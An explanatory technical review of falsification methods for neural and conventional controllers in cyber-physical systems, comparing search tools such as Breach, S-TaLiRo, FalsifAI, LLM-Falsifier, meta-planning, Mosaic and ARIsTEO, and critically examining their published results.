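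Breach and S-TaLiRo, two of the most widely used tools, each offer several of these algorithms. Song and colleagues used GNM and CMA-ES in Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR in S-TaLiRo. SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restarts) combines a statistical model of the input space with local searches, and restarts elsewhere when a local search stops making progress. S-TaLiRo usually used SOAR in the 2020 competition (Ernst et al., 2020, in *ARCH-COMP 2020*).

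### What happened on 32 controllers

Song and colleagues tested whether algorithms developed for conventional controllers also work on neural ones. They collected nine Simulink systems, each with a conventional controller: the four described earlier (ACC, fuel control, chemical reactor and water tank), plus lane keeping, automatic parking, a rocket landing, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. They then trained DRL controllers for all nine, trying several algorithms and reward functions and keeping the best variants. The search experiment covered the nine conventional controllers and 23 neural ones.

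Before the searches, each controller was run on 100 random inputs and scored on up to five kinds of requirement, including hard safety limits, recovery from disturbances and "liveness", which rules out controllers that stay safe by doing nothing. For ACC, liveness means that the ego car reaches at least 1 metre per second at some point. Every controller passed its liveness test. The searches looked only for violations of the hard safety limits. Each algorithm was run 30 times on each controller, with at most 300 simulations per run.

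The four algorithms' results differed most on the cruise control and the fuel control. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 30. It leaves out the DDPG version of the fuel control, on which all four algorithms failed in every run.

| Controller | GNM (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
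| ACC-DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ACC-TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ACC-SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| AFC, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| AFC-PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AFC-A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the fuel control system, only S-TaLiRo's algorithms found violations with the conventional controller, and only Breach's found them with the neural controllers, even though the engine model and the requirement were the same. An engineer who reused a test procedure tuned on the conventional controller would have missed the neural controllers' violations.

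Violations were easy to find in six other neural controllers. Every algorithm found one in at least 28 of 30 runs on three of the lane-keeping controllers, and in all 30 runs on the rocket controller and both parking controllers. The parking controllers failed on the first simulation.

No algorithm found a violation in any of the remaining 12 neural controllers. These were all three controllers for the chemical reactor, all three for the steam condenser, both for the wind turbine, both for the water tank, and the DDPG controllers for lane keeping and fuel control. Each went through 120 runs, or up to 36,000 simulations. The algorithms found violations in all nine conventional controllers except the one for parking.

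Song and colleagues evidently did not apply their rule for choosing systems throughout. They say that they searched only on systems that had never broken the hard safety limit in the random runs, but the steam condenser's PID controller had broken it in those runs, and it failed on the first simulation of every search. The wind turbine's neural controllers did worse on safety than the conventional one in the random runs, yet no search found a violation in them. The paper doesn't explain why.

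The same four algorithms also searched for violations in 16 hybrid controllers, which combined a conventional and a neural controller for four of the systems. Some hybrids averaged the two commands, some switched at random every 0.1 or 1 second, and some switched according to the state of the system. The algorithms found no violations in eight of the 16. Random switching every second was unsafe in the fuel control, where GNM found violations in 29 runs and CMA-ES in 30, although neither had found any with the conventional controller. No algorithm found a violation when the hybrid for the same engine averaged the commands or switched faster.

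### Did the searches fail, or were the controllers safe?

Song and colleagues conclude that falsification fails on several AI-enabled systems. On their project page, *RQ2*, they instead interpret the failure to find violations for the chemical reactor as a sign that its neural controllers are good. Either interpretation could be right, because nobody knows whether the 12 controllers in which the search found no violations have any.

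The controllers in which at least one algorithm found a violation are better evidence, since they are known to be unsafe. If another algorithm found no violation in one of them in all 30 runs, its search missed one that exists. This happened for five of the 11 unsafe neural controllers (the three for ACC and two for fuel control) and three of the eight unsafe conventional ones (in ACC, fuel control and the wind turbine). With so few controllers, these proportions hardly differ. The study therefore shows that single algorithms often miss violations, but gives little reason to think that they miss them more often when the controller is a neural network.

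Song and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures in *RQ2*. The first is that success partly depends on the search algorithm. The experiment tested this, and the table above supports it, but each algorithm ran in only one tool, so some of the difference may come from other features of Breach and S-TaLiRo. The second is that neural controllers produce runs with more local minima or non-differentiable points (kinks where the slope jumps). The paper only suggests this, since Song and colleagues did not map the robustness around the inputs or compare the number of local minima between the controllers.

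The explanation based on kinks is not very convincing, because none of the four algorithms needs a slope, so a kink does not stop them. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note, robustness is also non-smooth for any system, because its definition nests minima and maxima. Local minima are a more plausible cause, since a network can respond very differently to similar states, and a search that enters the wrong minimum may use its whole budget there. One could test this by computing robustness on a grid of inputs for a conventional and a neural controller, with the same plant and requirement, and counting the local minima.

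Flat regions can also defeat a search, and they can occur without a neural network. Ramezani's map of the ACC shows one example, and the automatic transmission that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested is another. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness of a requirement about gears stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 for large sets of inputs. Uniform random sampling found a violation of one such requirement in only one of ten runs and of another in only three, and it needed more than 900 simulations on average when it succeeded.

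### Looking inside the network

*FalsifAI* (2023) argues instead that robustness describes only the system's output, so it can't show whether the search has explored enough of the network's behaviour over many consecutive commands. Two inputs may have the same robustness even though one triggers a sequence of activations that no earlier input produced. FalsifAI therefore also rewards new behaviour inside the network.

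Its starting point is neuron coverage, an idea from the testing of image classifiers. A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a threshold for some test input, and a set of tests has high coverage if it covers many neurons. An image classifier processes each picture separately, but a controller runs hundreds of times in one drive, and the order of its activations matters. FalsifAI defines eight criteria of three kinds that take time into account:

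- a neuron is active at some time
- a neuron stays active for a given duration
- a neuron's activation changes by a given amount over time

*Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) gives an example of the third kind, positive differential neuron coverage, which counts a neuron as covered if its activation rises by more than a threshold h within an interval I. Suppose h is 0.4 and I is two control steps. A neuron that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.7 is covered because it rises by 0.6. A neuron that stays at 0.7 is not covered, although plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 would count both. A lead car that brakes suddenly is more likely to cause such a jump than one that slows down gradually.

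The framework has two loops. The outer loop explores by generating inputs and favouring those that increase coverage. The inner loop starts from one of these inputs and uses an ordinary falsification algorithm to lower the robustness. If the inner loop gets stuck, the outer loop supplies a new starting input that makes the network behave differently, which should help if local minima are the problem.

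*Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, a short 2021 paper, reports preliminary experiments on ACC in which the success rate was higher when the search considered coverage. Lyu later compared FalsifAI with Breach and S-TaLiRo on six models, with 30 runs each, and describes FalsifAI's success rate as significantly better. He also included a version called Fal_Inp, which explores by covering the input space and ignores neurons. FalsifAI's results were only "close to or better than" Fal_Inp's.

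If much of the gain comes from spreading the starting points over the input space, the ordinary searches probably explored too little. The network's internal activations may add something, but less than the comparison with Breach and S-TaLiRo suggests.

More generally, a test can achieve high neuron coverage without coming near a dangerous state, and a dangerous run may activate only neurons that harmless runs have already covered. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies and concluded that the field assumes higher coverage makes errors more likely to surface. They list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges.

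FalsifAI's design partly addresses this objection. Coverage only influences where the inner loop starts, and FalsifAI still identifies counterexamples by their negative robustness. A bad coverage criterion can therefore waste simulations but cannot produce a false alarm. The waste could still be considerable. The smaller ACC networks in *AUTOREPAIR* have just 30 hidden neurons, so if a criterion marks each neuron as covered or not, at most 30 inputs can increase coverage.

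Measuring coverage also requires access to the network's activations. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) points out that such methods assume an accessible controller or plant and collect intermediate information from it. A manufacturer testing its own controller has this access, but a company that buys a controller as a sealed component may not.

### Language models as search algorithms

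Another way to improve the search is to use what the signals mean. Breach and S-TaLiRo receive only ten numbers and a score, so they have to find by trial and error that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues presented LLM-Falsifier, which uses a large language model to choose the next input.

The tool gives the model a prompt with the STL requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, the prompt lists the robustness, some values of the output signals, and the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness. In the transmission example, the run that peaked at 119.6 has its critical time at 20 seconds, which indicates that the car needs more speed just before then. The model returns one new input, the tool simulates it, and the loop continues.

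In their main experiment, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. They compared it with uniform random sampling and with the best tool from the 2025 competition for each requirement. Each method had ten runs. The competition allowed 1,500 simulations per run, but LLM-Falsifier had only 100 because of the language model's cost. It ranked first on 12 requirements and tied for first on two. On six requirements, it found a counterexample with the first simulation in every run, which a purely numerical algorithm could do only by luck.

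The results for neural controllers were much more mixed. Three requirements concern a network that levitates a magnet (NN, NNβ and NNx), and one concerns a steam condenser with a recurrent network (SC). On all four, the best competition tool was FReaK, which builds a model of the system that takes less computation to run and searches that model instead. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs.

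| Requirement | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier | Uniform random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| NNβ | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| NNx | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| SC | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The language model did worse than random sampling on NN, and its smaller budget does not explain the difference. If random sampling needs 38.6 simulations on average, roughly 2.6% of inputs cause violations, and 100 random simulations would find one about 93% of the time. The language model succeeded in one run of ten.

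The larger model's success on NNx probably did not depend on knowing what the signals meant. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with a reduced prompt that contained no signal names and no requirement. It also found a violation on NNx with its first input in all ten runs. The most likely explanation is that some simple input, such as the same value at every control point, is a counterexample. Language models tend to propose simple inputs, while uniform sampling almost never produces them.

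The names did help in the transmission benchmarks. With the reduced prompt, gpt-5-nano needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one run. With the names and the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4 and succeeded in every run. These benchmarks have been public for years, so this comparison can't rule out that the names also led the model to reproduce solutions from its training data. But on one requirement about a line of cars chasing each other, the number of successful runs fell from ten to five when the prompt included the names and the requirement, and rose only to seven with the full prompt.

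A search that uses fewer simulations isn't necessarily faster. On the transmission benchmarks, each iteration with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 seconds on average. Some of the ACC experiments took 1.5 seconds per simulation, and at that speed a conventional algorithm could try more than 50 inputs in the same time. Language models are therefore most attractive when the simulator is slow and its signals have descriptive names. Larger models with more reasoning did better on most requirements, so stronger models may improve on these results.

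### When the input is a whole scene

In all the examples so far, the tester can choose the input signal freely. For a car that steers by lidar or camera, a tester can't write down a realistic sequence of images in advance, because what the sensor records at each moment depends on where the car has driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the environment as the input and let the simulator produce the images. Their paper appeared in a journal in May 2026, but the figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

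Meta-planning is a search method that builds a tree of tested scenes. Each node contains an environment, the car's complete run in it and all the sensor readings. To add a node, the algorithm picks an existing one, moves some of the obstacles and simulates the car again. The new simulation can start when the sensor first detects a moved obstacle, because the drive up to that point is the same as before.

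The simplest version picks nodes at random. A greedy version picks the node whose run came closest to a collision. The most elaborate versions use RRT (rapidly exploring random trees), an algorithm from robot motion planning. They act greedily in 80% of the steps. In the other 20%, they generate a random scene and extend the node most similar to it, which pushes the tree into unexplored areas. The "simplified" RRT compares only the obstacles, while the full RRT also compares the car's paths, which requires simulating the random scenes.

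Elimelech and colleagues tested a neural controller, trained with SAC, that had to drive a small car along a winding track without hitting three round obstacles or leaving the track. The search could place the obstacles anywhere on the track. Robustness is not well defined for this task, so the guided methods instead used the car's smallest distance from an obstacle or the edge of the track. Each method ran 20 times. The table shows the average effort to find a failure. One control step is one query to the network.

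| Method | Environments tested | Control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 182.05 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 193.80 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123.14 | 7,901 |
| Meta-planning, random tree, any change | 135.00 | 7,192 |
| Meta-planning, random tree, small changes | 133.60 | 6,537 |
| Meta-planning, greedy | 115.70 | 5,503 |
| Meta-planning, simplified RRT | 96.05 | 4,703 |
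| Meta-planning, full RRT | 88.75 | 4,524 |

The genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most promising scenes, tested more environments than random sampling, so guidance by distance alone is not enough to reduce the number of environments tested. The full RRT needed 61% fewer control steps than random sampling and 43% fewer than Bayesian optimisation. The random tree, which has no guidance, also needed fewer steps than Bayesian optimisation, although it tested more environments.

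Elimelech and colleagues credit this to the partial simulations. They are probably partly right, since the random tree with any change used about 53 steps per environment and random sampling about 64. But the genetic algorithm, which has no partial simulation, averaged only 52, so something else must also affect the number. The Bayesian optimiser is not a very strong baseline, because it ran with the default settings of a general-purpose package and needed a fixed number of obstacles and a special coordinate system to work. The experiment supports meta-planning as a promising way to search scenes, but it used only one controller on one track, and the size of the advantage could be quite different with others.

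## How does an abstract model learned from simulations guide the search?

Mosaic, a framework by Xie and colleagues, guides its search using the hundreds of states the system passes through in each simulated run. Most falsification algorithms use only the run's robustness. Mosaic first simulates the system 20,000 times with random inputs and condenses the recordings into a small abstract model. It uses this model to estimate how likely the system is to become unsafe soon after reaching a given state, and the search prioritizes inputs that lead to states with a high estimate. Mosaic's runtime monitor also uses the model, and switches to a conventional controller when the estimate is high. The framework appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* in February 2026. The figures below are from the preprint.

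### Turning recordings into a finite model

Mosaic starts by treating the whole system as a Moore machine, a model whose state changes in response to inputs and whose output depends only on its current state. The input is the controller's command, and the output is the robustness, which for a requirement such as "always keep a safe gap" is the margin at that moment. Nobody can write down the full machine, because its states are continuous and its rules are unknown, but every simulation records part of it. Mosaic builds a finite model from these parts by simplifying the states, commands, transitions and outputs.

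A recorded state consists of many measurements. Principal component analysis replaces them with new variables, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first captures as much of the variation in the recordings as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Mosaic keeps the first three and divides the range of each into ten equal intervals, which makes 10³ = 1,000 cells. All recorded states in the same cell count as one state of the abstract model.

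Commands are rounded to whole numbers, so accelerations of 1.2 and 0.9 metres per second squared both become 1. This works only if the unit suits the system. If a controller's commands all lie between 0 and 0.4, they all round to 0, and the model cannot distinguish them.

To get the transition probabilities, Mosaic counts. For a cell s, a command a and a next cell s′, the probability is

ρ(s, a, s′) = (recorded steps from s to s′ under a) / (all recorded steps from s under a)

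Finally, each cell gets the label "unsafe" if even one of its recorded states has robustness that is negative or below a chosen threshold, and "safe" otherwise.

The result is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. In Mosaic, each state also has its safety label. The model for the cruise control trained with SAC has 1,507 states and 23,396 transitions, and the model for a chemical reactor controller trained with TD3 has 323 states and 2,087 transitions. A model can have far fewer than 1,000 states because the random runs never enter many of the cells.

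### What the simplification loses

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the recordings vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for safety. Suppose the recorded state of the cruise control includes the positions of both cars. At 30 metres per second, the ego car covers 1,500 metres in 50 seconds, so much of the variation is in how far the two cars have driven, which is irrelevant to safety. The gap between them varies much less. The grid could then separate drives by their progress along the road and group together quite different gaps.

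A related framework avoids this by grouping states according to how well they satisfy each requirement. According to its project page, *semantics abstraction*, the framework first scales the degree of satisfaction to a range from −1 to 1 so that requirements with different units can be compared. The page also describes a trade-off between a model with few states and one whose states closely match the recorded ones. In Mosaic, using 20 intervals per dimension instead of ten would make 8,000 cells, and using six dimensions instead of three would make a million. Most of the million cells would contain few recordings or none, so their transition probabilities would be unreliable or missing.

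Mosaic tries to improve precision only where it is needed. For each cell, the refinement algorithm computes the variance of the recorded states' robustness. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the algorithm trains a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones, and then rebuilds the model with the new boundary. A cell whose states have robustness values of 3, 1 and −2 metres has a variance of 4.2, so the algorithm would try to separate the third state from the other two. The SAC model has 1,507 states, more than the 1,000 the grid alone allows, so refinement did split cells.

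Variance is an odd trigger, however. A cell with margins of 40 and 60 metres has a variance of 100, but both states are safe, so they don't need to be separated. The experiments used a threshold of 0, which practically every cell with two or more different states exceeds. Checking whether a cell contains both safe and unsafe states would be simpler.

### Calculating the risk

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event in a model such as an MDP from the transition probabilities, without sampling any runs. Mosaic uses a tool for this called PRISM and writes its question in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for such probabilities:

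P>0.8 [ F≤10 (rob = −1) ]

F≤10 means "at some point within ten steps", and rob = −1 labels an unsafe cell. The formula is true of a cell if the probability of reaching an unsafe cell from it within ten steps is greater than 0.8.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the recordings contain 40 steps from cell A under a certain command. Ten of them enter an unsafe cell and 30 enter cell B, so the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. If B leads to the unsafe cell with probability 0.6, the risk within two steps is

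0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

which is below the threshold of 0.8. If B leads there with probability 0.8, the risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, and Mosaic treats A as dangerous.

The same rule works for any number of steps. The risk from an unsafe cell is 1. For any other cell, the risk within n steps is the average of the next cells' risks within n − 1 steps, weighted by the probability of moving to each. If B leads to the unsafe cell with probability 0.6 and back to A with probability 0.4, the risk from A is 0.70 within two steps, 0.775 within three and 0.91 within four. Whether the risk from A exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how many steps the query covers.

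The example has only one command in each cell. An MDP specifies what may happen after each command but not which command the controller chooses, so the risk in a cell can depend on that choice. Suppose the recordings also contain braking in cell A, and braking always leads to a cell from which the system can't become unsafe. The two-step risk is then 0.70 if the controller makes the worst choice and 0 if it makes the best one. PRISM can compute the maximum probability over all choices. A formula such as P>0.8 is usually read more strictly, as requiring the probability to exceed 0.8 for every possible choice. Xie and colleagues refer only to "the probability", so it is unclear from their definition which of the two they mean.

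A neural controller gives one fixed command for each exact state, so it doesn't choose among actions. The risk in a cell depends on where in the cell the system is and on the command the network gives there. A Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions, would average over the commands the controller gave in the recordings. This may suit the search better, because the search tests one particular controller.

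The project page *Safety Analysis for AI-enabled Cyber-Physical System* describes Mosaic as "a lightweight formal analysis technique". The calculation is formal, but its result holds only for the abstract model, whose probabilities are estimates. The estimated probability is 0.75 whether three of four recorded steps had unsafe outcomes or 3,000 of 4,000 did, although the second estimate is far more reliable. The estimates also depend on how the random runs were generated. The lead car's acceleration is not an action in the MDP, so the model treats its effects as chance. A risk of 0.8 therefore applies when the lead car accelerates and brakes as randomly as in the 20,000 simulations, which is different from the risk on a road.

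Another assumption is that the next cell depends only on the current cell and the command. A car takes time to respond to a command, so one that enters cell A while speeding up is at greater risk than one that enters it while braking. If the three variables don't capture this difference, the model assigns both cars the same risk.

### A search in two stages

Mosaic combines the model with ordinary hill climbing. The global stage decides which inputs deserve more attention, and the local stage varies an input to lower its robustness. A queue connects the two:

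1. Fill the queue with random inputs.
2. Take the first input from the queue.
3. Simulate the system with this input and compute the robustness. If it is negative, return the input as a counterexample and stop.
4. Otherwise, use the abstract model to check whether the run passed through a dangerous state. If so, put the input at the back of the queue.
5. Let hill climbing propose a new input based on the earlier ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the local budget is used up.
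6. Return to step 2, unless the global budget is used up too.

Suppose a random drive has a robustness of 12 metres. Hill climbing makes the lead car brake harder, which lowers the robustness to 7 metres, and the model gives a risk of 0.85. The new drive joins the back of the queue and later becomes the starting point of a new local search. Because the oldest inputs come first, the search has to work through the other starting points before it gets back to this one, so it can't keep returning to its latest find.

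The model only selects the starting points for later local searches. Step 3 runs the full simulation of every input before the model is used, so every counterexample is a real violation in the simulator, never a spurious one that appears only in the simpler model. For the same reason, the model doesn't save any simulations.

With a strict "always" requirement, every queued input comes from a run that stayed safe, because a violation would have ended the search. The model therefore picks out safe runs that reached a situation that usually led to danger in the recorded runs. Robustness gives a different warning because it measures how close the run itself came to a violation.

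However, the model's forecast covers only a small part of each run. For falsification, Xie and colleagues apply the query to the state five seconds into the simulation. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, a ten-step forecast ends at six seconds, in a drive that lasts 50. For the chemical reactor, the requirement applies only from 27 to 30 seconds, so each step would have to last at least 2.2 seconds for the forecast to reach that period.

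The early query also limits which drives the model can distinguish. Suppose the input consists of five ten-second segments and every drive begins with the cars in the same positions. The state at five seconds then depends only on the first segment, so the model gives the same risk to two drives that share that segment, even if the lead car later brakes to a halt in one and pulls away in the other. Only the hill climbing can guide the search over the other four segments. Checking the model every few seconds, as Mosaic's monitor does, would use much more of the run.

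### How accurate are the labels?

To test the abstract models, Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 more random runs for each of nine neural controllers. For every state in these runs, they compared the label based on its actual robustness with the label of its cell. The two labels matched for an average of 86.04% of states in the cruise control, 99.99% in the fuel control and 99.91% in the chemical reactor. They suggest that the match was lower for the cruise control because its state has more dimensions, so the number of intervals and components would need more tuning.

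These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many states were unsafe. If only one state in 1,000 is unsafe, a model that labels every state safe agrees in 99.9% of cases but finds no unsafe states.

The falsification results allow a rough check of the 99.99% agreement for the fuel control. On one of the two controllers, Breach's successful runs needed 212.5 simulations on average, so the budget must have been at least 213. Random sampling found a violation in eight of 30 runs. If it had the same budget, about one random simulation in 700 violates the requirement. Even if every moment of those simulations were unsafe, labelling every state safe would give an agreement of more than 99.8%. For the other controller, where random sampling succeeded in six runs, the figure is about 99.9%. An agreement of 99.99% is therefore only slightly better than that of a model that labels every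 state safe, and unsafe states contribute too little to it to show whether the model recognises them.

The published figures for the cruise control contradict each other. One controller, ACC-DNN₁, is a network with three layers of 50 neurons that learned from a conventional controller. When Xie and colleagues tested their runtime monitor, this network on its own kept a minimum gap in only 51% of the time steps, averaged over 100 random drives, so at least 49% of the drives must have contained a violation. The falsification experiment uses the stricter safe-gap rule, so random sampling should have found a violation within two or three simulations, but it found none in 25 of 30 runs and needed 83 simulations on average in the other five.

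The two experiments probably used different inputs or different minimum gaps, but the preprint doesn't mention this. The label agreement for ACC-DNN₁ was 84.15%, which is good if half of the states are unsafe but poor if almost none are, because labelling every state safe would then agree more often.

It would be more informative to report the share of unsafe states that the model labels unsafe and the share of its unsafe labels that are correct. Because the search relies on transition probabilities as well as labels, it would also help to test the risk estimates directly. For example, one could check whether about 80% of the new states to which the model assigns a risk of about 0.8 lead to a violation within ten steps.

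### What the model adds to the search

The falsification experiment covered the same nine controllers: five for the cruise control, two for the fuel control and two for the chemical reactor. Pairing each controller with each of its system's requirements gives 16 problems. The cruise control had the strict and recovery requirements described earlier, the fuel control had two of the same kind, with 1.5 seconds to recover, and the reactor had one. The abstract models always used labels based on the strict requirements, so in a recovery problem a high risk means only that a violation is likely to begin, not that it will last.

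Xie and colleagues compared four methods, with 30 runs each: random sampling, Breach with CMA-ES, Mosaic, and a variant of Mosaic without model checking. Like Mosaic, the variant uses a queue and hill climbing, but it adds random inputs to the queue instead of inputs that the model selects. Comparing Mosaic with this variant is the most useful because the difference in their results indicates what the abstract model contributes.

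Mosaic was the best method on 13 of the 16 problems, with ties in the number of successes going to the method that used fewer simulations. On nine problems, it had more successes than any other method. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 30 for all the cruise control problems and for the strict fuel control requirement. On the four problems not shown, Mosaic had the most successes on one and tied on three.

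| Controller and requirement | Random sampling | Breach | Mosaic without the model | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC-DDPG, strict | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| ACC-SAC, strict | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| ACC-TD3, strict | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| ACC-DNN₁, strict | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| ACC-DNN₂, strict | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| ACC-DDPG, recovery | 0 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| ACC-SAC, recovery | 0 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| ACC-TD3, recovery | 1 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
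| ACC-DNN₁, recovery | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| ACC-DNN₂, recovery | 0 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| AFC-DNN₁, strict | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| AFC-DNN₂, strict | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Total out of 360 | 38 | 99 | 141 | 171 |

Mosaic had 72 more successes than Breach over these 12 problems, but 42 of these additional successes also occurred without the model. More than half of the advantage therefore comes from the queue and the repeated local searches. The model accounts for the other 30 successes.

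Mosaic succeeded more often than the variant without the model on nine of the 12 problems, but usually by only a few runs. With 30 runs per method, a difference of up to about seven successes can easily arise by chance. Only ACC-TD3 with the strict requirement had a larger difference, which accounts for 11 of the 30 additional successes.

On two problems, the search succeeded more often without the model, in nine runs rather than four on ACC-DDPG and in 19 rather than 12 on AFC-DNN₁. Xie and colleagues suggest that Mosaic spent too much time on suspicious regions, while random starting points happened to lead to a violation sooner. This could well happen if the model forecasts only the beginning of the run, because an input that looks dangerous at first may be harmless later on. However, both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

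The search also took longer with the model, even though it needed fewer simulations. In successful runs on AFC-DNN₂, Mosaic needed an average of 62.8 simulations and took 422 seconds, while the variant needed 76.7 and took 199 seconds. The variant could therefore run about twice in the time Mosaic takes to run once. Mosaic would have the advantage if each simulation took minutes, because the number of simulations would then have more effect on the total time.

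The experiment doesn't include a search that queues the runs with the lowest robustness. Such a search would need neither the 20,000 recordings nor PRISM, because the robustness of every run is already known when Mosaic uses the model. Mosaic's queue contains inputs that the search has already tried and partly improved, while the variant's queue has new random ones. Some of the 30 additional successes may therefore come from returning to improved inputs, which a search could also do without an abstract model.

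### Errors in the published results

Several statements in the preprint don't match its results. It describes random sampling as the worst method, unable to outperform any of the others, but random sampling found a violation of the reactor requirement in all 30 runs on CSTR-DDPG, while Breach found one in only 18. Random sampling also beat Breach on ACC-DNN₁ and AFC-DNN₂ with the strict requirements. The text says Mosaic lost on AFC-DNN₁ under the recovery requirement, but in the results it lost under the strict one.

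The result for CSTR-DDPG is also hard to reconcile with that of Song and colleagues, who found no violation in any of their neural controllers for the reactor, including one trained with DDPG. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, random sampling needed only 23.8 simulations on average to find a violation. The controller, the inputs or the requirement must have differed between the two experiments.

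A more serious problem is that some figures appear twice. In three cases, the average time and the average number of simulations are identical for two different experiments:

| Average time and simulations | Mosaic without the model, strict requirement | Mosaic, recovery requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 560.4 seconds, 90.6 simulations | ACC-DDPG (9 successes) | ACC-DDPG (9 successes) |
| 248.5 seconds, 67.8 simulations | ACC-SAC (15 successes) | ACC-TD3 (16 successes) |
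| 307.6 seconds, 87.2 simulations | ACC-TD3 (11 successes) | ACC-SAC (11 successes) |

Three such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one figure in each pair is probably a copying error. In the other results, Mosaic took between 3.5 and 6.7 seconds per simulation, and the variant without the model took between 1.5 and 3.1. The repeated figures work out at 6.2, 3.7 and 3.5 seconds per simulation, which fits Mosaic and not the variant, so the wrong entries are probably those for the variant under the strict requirement.

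Those entries include the nine successes on ACC-DDPG (the model's clearest loss on the cruise control) and the 11 on ACC-TD3 (its largest gain). The success counts may be correct even if the times are not, but relying on those counts seems unwise.

Six of the 12 problems in the results table contain none of the repeated figures. These are the four with ACC-DNN₁ and ACC-DNN₂ and the two for the fuel control. In 180 runs each on these problems, Breach succeeded 38 times, the variant without the abstract model 85 times and Mosaic 94 times. Mosaic's advantage over Breach is still large, at 56 more successes, but the variant also has 47 more than Breach. The variant, which runs a local search around each random starting point in a queue, does nearly as well as Mosaic on these problems.

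## What else can stand in for the simulator during the search?

Some tools run most of the search on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the simulator and needs less computation, and use the full simulator mainly to check the results. Mosaic instead simulates every input in full. A surrogate can replace the whole system or only one part, such as the controller, the physics or the component that interprets camera images. Because surrogates are not fully accurate, the search may return spurious counterexamples, which violate the requirement only in the surrogate.

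### Replacing the whole system

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, developed a tool called ARIsTEO for very slow simulators. Their main example is a satellite model that needs about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation. A search with 300 simulations would take 17.5 days. ARIsTEO instead works in rounds:

1. Simulate the full system once and record its inputs and outputs.
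2. Fit a surrogate to the recordings.
3. Search the surrogate for a violation with S-TaLiRo.
4. Simulate the full system with the input that the search found. If the system violates the requirement, return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious. Add the new recording to the data and go back to step 2.

The surrogate is a formula with adjustable coefficients. One of the simplest forms computes the next output y from recent outputs and recent inputs u:

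y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2)

Fitting means choosing the coefficients that minimise the mean squared difference between the formula's outputs and the recorded ones. One simulation is enough to start with because it contains many time steps. The satellite model's signals are sampled every 0.0312 seconds, so a single run provides about 2.8 million samples.

Step 4 catches false alarms but not missed violations. If the surrogate predicts that a dangerous input is safe, the input never reaches the full simulator, and the mistake remains until a later refit happens to correct it.

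ARIsTEO saves time on the satellite by trying inputs on the surrogate instead of the full simulator. On average, one simulation in S-TaLiRo took 8,336 seconds (longer than the 84 minutes quoted above), and one round of ARIsTEO after the first took 9,865 seconds. Refitting the surrogate and trying up to 100 inputs on it therefore added about 25 minutes. Ten rounds take 29 hours and try up to 1,000 inputs on the surrogate, while 1,000 full simulations would take 96 days.

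With a fast simulator, the same method may save no time. Suppose each round runs one simulation, which takes 1.5 seconds, and the extra work takes another 30 seconds. Ten rounds then take 315 seconds, enough time for an ordinary search to run 210 full simulations.

Repeating the experiments on the satellite would have taken about 50 years, so Menghi and colleagues compared the tools on five fast models, none of which had a neural controller. They used the satellite's timings to work out how many simulations each tool could run in the same time. This gave ARIsTEO 5 to 15 rounds and S-TaLiRo 7 to 19 simulations. The table shows the share of runs that found a violation, averaged over six budgets with 100 runs each.

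| Model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 95% | 8% |
| Fuel control (AFC) | 100% | 85% |
| Health-care model with ten inputs | 31% | 12% |
| Smart-home model, one input | 6% | 6% |
| Smart-home model, two inputs | 7% | 8% |

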